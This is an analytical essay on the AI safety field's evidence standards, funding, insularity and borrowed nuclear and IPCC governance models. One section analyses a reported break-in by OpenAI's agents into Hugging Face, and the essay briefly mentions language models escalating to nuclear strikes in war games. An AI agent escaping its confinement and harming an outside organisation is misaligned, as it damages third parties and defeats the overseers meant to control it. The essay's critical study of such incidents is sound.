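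The task is also unusually hard, because safety researchers often have to show that something will not happen. If a tester runs a model 3,000 times and sees nothing dangerous, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate of dangerous behaviour is below about one in 1,000, since a rate that high would still give 3,000 clean runs about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million clean runs. Even that many would be weak evidence if the model can tell a test from real use, because it might behave differently in real use.

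In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend.

| Practice | Papers that followed it |
|---|---|
| Discussed limitations or remaining risk | 9 |
| Reported worst-case or adversarial results | 4 |
| Met the standard for transparency | 1 |
| Met the standard for complete reporting | 1 |
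| Cited an independent check of the main claim | 0 |

Navaie coded the papers alone and calls the results indicative, with a larger study under way. The absence of independent replications is also less serious than it sounds, because other teams have seldom had time to replicate a result when the paper announcing it comes out. Navaie says that independent replications are uncommon in mainstream AI too, though he did not count them there. His more useful finding is that all four papers on adversarial testing or robustness reported worst cases, while none of the six on training methods or the inner workings of models did. Researchers in the same field evidently expect different kinds of evidence from one another.

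Navaie proposes eight principles to close these gaps. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, report failures, keep a running list of what they don't know, and commission at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim. Reviewers would publish their attempts to break a result next to the result. He claims that following the principles would make a paper's safety claim easier for others to check, not that it would show the system to be safe.

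### One community, several factions or a movement?

The field has never had a single policy aim. Three of McLean's interviewees opposed campaigning for a pause in AI development and one supported it, though the open letter of July 2026 suggests that opinion may have moved since. Members also disagree about the AI companies. Concern about safety helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, but five interviewees thought it was probably bad that these three existed. Bernardi thought that OpenAI might have done more good than harm, since its early release of ChatGPT made officials take notice.

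Researchers agree more about the next step than about the final goal. Adam Gleave, founder of FAR.AI, which published the interviews, said that safety and ethics researchers both want more testing, independent audits and a ban on deploying systems that fail safety criteria. The arms controllers Adler described as an epistemic community also agreed on the next step without sharing a final goal.

A political movement has also grown up around the experts. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest in San Francisco in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, wants the field to ally with people who are angry about jobs, surveillance and data centres. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that such a coalition would drop existential risk and that the experts would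 lose their credibility. If the field does what McCoy wants, the alliance will look like the environmental coalition in the whaling dispute, whose members wanted the same outcome without sharing the cetologists' theory.

AI safety is best described as a movement containing an epistemic community that is divided into factions. The community's members share values and a broad belief that people could lose control of advanced AI. They are only beginning to develop common standards of proof, and they agree mainly on short-term policy. Finding the same donors behind two organisations does not establish which faction each belongs to.

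### Five points of comparison

| | Cold War strategists | Climate scientists | American reactor operators | AI safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Mainly the military and universities | Mainly governments | Power companies | AI companies, a few large donors, some governments |
| Who employs the experts? | RAND, universities, later the government | Universities and public institutes | Power companies | AI companies, nonprofits, universities |
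| Who can check claims? | For secret work, people with clearance | Anyone, for temperature data | Other operators and the regulator | Anyone, for open models, but only people the company admits for the newest ones |
| How fast do results arrive? | Perhaps never | Over years or decades | Within days for a breakdown, decades for a meltdown | Within days for a test, unknown for loss of control |
| Is there an outside regulator? | No, though Congress controlled the money | No, though governments approve IPCC summaries | Yes, the NRC, which can close a plant | No American agency licenses the newest models |

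In funding and access, AI safety most resembles RAND. Transformer reports that American federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, so nonprofits turn to donors with ties to effective altruism. When the article appeared, Coefficient Giving alone had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for advanced AI. The same donors fund much of the training, including MATS, and this may matter more than any research grant because training affects who enters the field. RAND could give the Air Force unwelcome findings because both wanted the bombers to survive. A donor who fears AI also has a reason to want honest answers, but may be slower to fund research that concludes the danger is small.

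AI companies control their employees' work more directly. A former OpenAI employee described the company's review of papers as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who commented mostly on appearances. Another former researcher said that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its drawbacks. These accounts come from two unnamed people, but they describe a bias that readers cannot detect because they don't see the unpublished papers. McLean adds that contracts limit what some researchers can say about a former employer, sometimes for life.

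Some of the government's own testers come from the same circle. Paul Christiano was head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation when Transformer's article appeared. METR had grown out of his research group, and he was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. These ties don't show poor judgement, and the government would struggle to find someone equally competent without them, as the AEC did with reactor experts.

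### Criticism from inside

Eight of the 17 experts told McLean the field was too insular. Two said it had dismissed AI ethics too quickly, two wanted more contact with universities, two thought researchers trained in mathematics and computing undervalued other disciplines, and two complained about jargon. Gillian Hadfield gave an example of how this insularity can affect research. She thinks engineers tend to assume there is a fixed list of "human values" for a machine to learn, whereas social scientists think norms come from how people deal with one another and change over time. If she is right, some alignment research is trying to solve the wrong problem, which a sociologist on the team might have noticed.

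Transformer gives examples of the insularity. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said that when choosing people for a new team, he found it much easier to consider someone he already knew. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, and some replied that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, rediscover methods already published. Other researchers compared work on "scheming" AI with experiments fifty years ago in which scientists overestimated apes' ability to use language, partly because they hoped to find it.

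Four of McLean's interviewees also thought members defer too much to a few leading thinkers. One, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people defer without realising it. If so, a newcomer may mistake repeated opinions for independent support, as in the guessing experiment.

The field's defenders can point to its openness. RAND's strategists questioned their own advice in papers that outsiders could not read, while anybody can read the arguments on LessWrong. Online discussion is also fast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, said that even the quickest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is in poor shape, since some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews. Defenders can also point to real dissent. Gleave told McLean that the safety community had quite possibly harmed the world,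 and his organisation, FAR.AI, published the remark. Transformer criticised a network that its own main funder largely pays for.

This openness has limits. Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, the more selective site linked to LessWrong, but writers can join only if existing members trust them, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Most of the dissent is also about how to reduce the danger rather than whether it exists. McLean's interviewees all accepted the basic premise, whereas 43% of Field's respondents thought that catastrophic risks were overstated. Even a forum with plenty of argument may have few posts from people who hold that view.

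### What the Hugging Face break-in tested

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave AI safety researchers a real event to learn from, something the strategists never had. The break-in harmed Hugging Face, an outside company that could examine its own systems. METR and Redwood, which investigated the break-in, share some donors with the campaigners for a slowdown, but readers can compare their account with those of OpenAI and Hugging Face.

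The break-in is strong evidence for some of the field's claims and almost none for others:

| Claim | What the break-in adds |
|---|---|
| AI agents can harm real organisations without anyone ordering them to | Direct support |
| Developers can reliably confine the agents they test | Direct evidence against it |
| People can always turn off an AI that misbehaves | Some evidence against it, because somebody has to notice in time |
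| Advanced AI will try to preserve itself | Support only if the agents acted to avoid being shut down or changed |
| AI is likely to cause human extinction | Very little |
| Governments should slow AI development | Nothing without further arguments about costs and alternatives |

The fourth claim is the easiest to get wrong. An agent may break rules while pursuing the task its developers set, because they failed to rule out a harmful method. That is dangerous, but it does not mean the agent has a goal of its own. Investigators can narrow the question by studying the agent's records and repeating the test under different instructions, whereas nobody can wait for a result when the question is extinction.

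One correct warning is also weak evidence of a field's general reliability. The researcher Alex Turner told McLean that Nick Bostrom's influential book *Superintelligence* (2014) had wrongly treated a possible fault of some AI systems as an inherent property of a whole training method. Bernardi's account of the early theory suggests another mistake. A fair assessment would collect the field's dated predictions and score them all, including the failures, as Hausfather and colleagues did with 17 projections of global temperature. The field makes many forecasts, so there should be plenty to score.

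The break-in also resembles the 1977 accident at Davis-Besse, a warning that operators of similar reactors never received. AI companies have less excuse than those operators because their warning was public.

### Borrowing from nuclear power and the IPCC

Many people who study AI policy already look to these older fields for models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. They often cite the same obstacles to applying those lessons to AI. AI is software that people can copy, while nuclear weapons need rare materials. Private companies lead AI development, and the technology changes faster than treaties or agencies can. No event has produced the kind of agreement about danger that followed Hiroshima.

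Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is useful even where it fails, because learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is a lesson too. This is true, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to discredit. Her selection also favours the analogy, since she included only works that used nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Each design borrowed from nuclear policy therefore needs to be tested separately.

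The International AI Safety Report is the closest counterpart to an IPCC assessment. Governments commissioned it after a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. About 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. The report's writers control the wording, which gives it the independence that Haas came to favour, but its evidence is weaker than that in the IPCC's volumes on physical science. The writers cannot download the newest models' training records the way climate scientists can download temperature data, and few people have independently checked the literature they summarise. Disagreement about AI risk is a smaller problem than it looks, because the IPCC also began before scientists agreed on the cause of warming.

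Embedded evaluators are the closest thing in AI to the inspectors whom American reactor operators sent to one another's plants through INPO. METR's staff at Anthropic have an advantage over INPO's teams because they can publish their conclusions. But a bad grade from INPO also raised a company's insurance premiums, whereas METR can only damage a developer's reputation. Neither can order a shutdown, and the Peach Bottom nuclear plant kept running until the NRC closed it.

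AI companies also have less reason than reactor operators had to let rivals inspect them. In the early 1980s most American utilities sold electricity in their own territories, so they lost little by showing others how they ran their plants. An AI company's training methods may be its main advantage over rivals. Some of the works Hatz reviews suggest ways to put pressure on companies, such as compulsory incident reports, a duty on developers to show that risks stay below a set level, and liability rules modelled on those for nuclear accidents. If one company's accident could cost all the others money, they would have a reason to care about its safety, as reactor operators did.

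The third design is arms control led by scientists. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at an American national laboratory, argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI researchers should work with diplomats to define which military uses are dangerous and how to check for them. Their main worry is verification. When the United States and the Soviet Union banned intermediate-range missiles in 1987, the forbidden SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show what an AI system will do, and the study of models' inner workings is not mature enough for experts to accept its results as proof.

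The strategists had another advantage, which Fujimoto and Benz do not discuss. Their claim about missile defence was specific enough for Sakharov's own calculations to support it. Field's respondents disagreed about whether future AI will be a tool or an agent, and AI researchers who go to Geneva or Beijing would bring that disagreement with them. They might do better with a narrow proposal. Fujimoto and Benz cite war games in which language models playing national leaders sometimes escalated to nuclear strikes. Any country's military could repeat that experiment on its own models without trusting the Americans.

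Some AI proposals use the language of the nuclear age but lack the caution that came with it. "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" would deter any country from seeking sole control of the most powerful AI by threatening to sabotage its project. Fujimoto and Benz call this a prominent example of arms control. By the logic behind the ABM Treaty, it could make a crisis worse, because a country that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its project or finish it quickly, which gives its rival a reason to attack early.

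The most promising borrowed idea is that inspectors might count advanced chips much as they account for uranium, since chips are physical objects from a few suppliers. A study by Mauricio Baker in Hatz's review concludes that this could make verification about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons, if governments develop the methods in time. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. Counting them also wouldn't stop a finished model from spreading, since anyone who obtains its weights (the numbers that training produces) can copy them.
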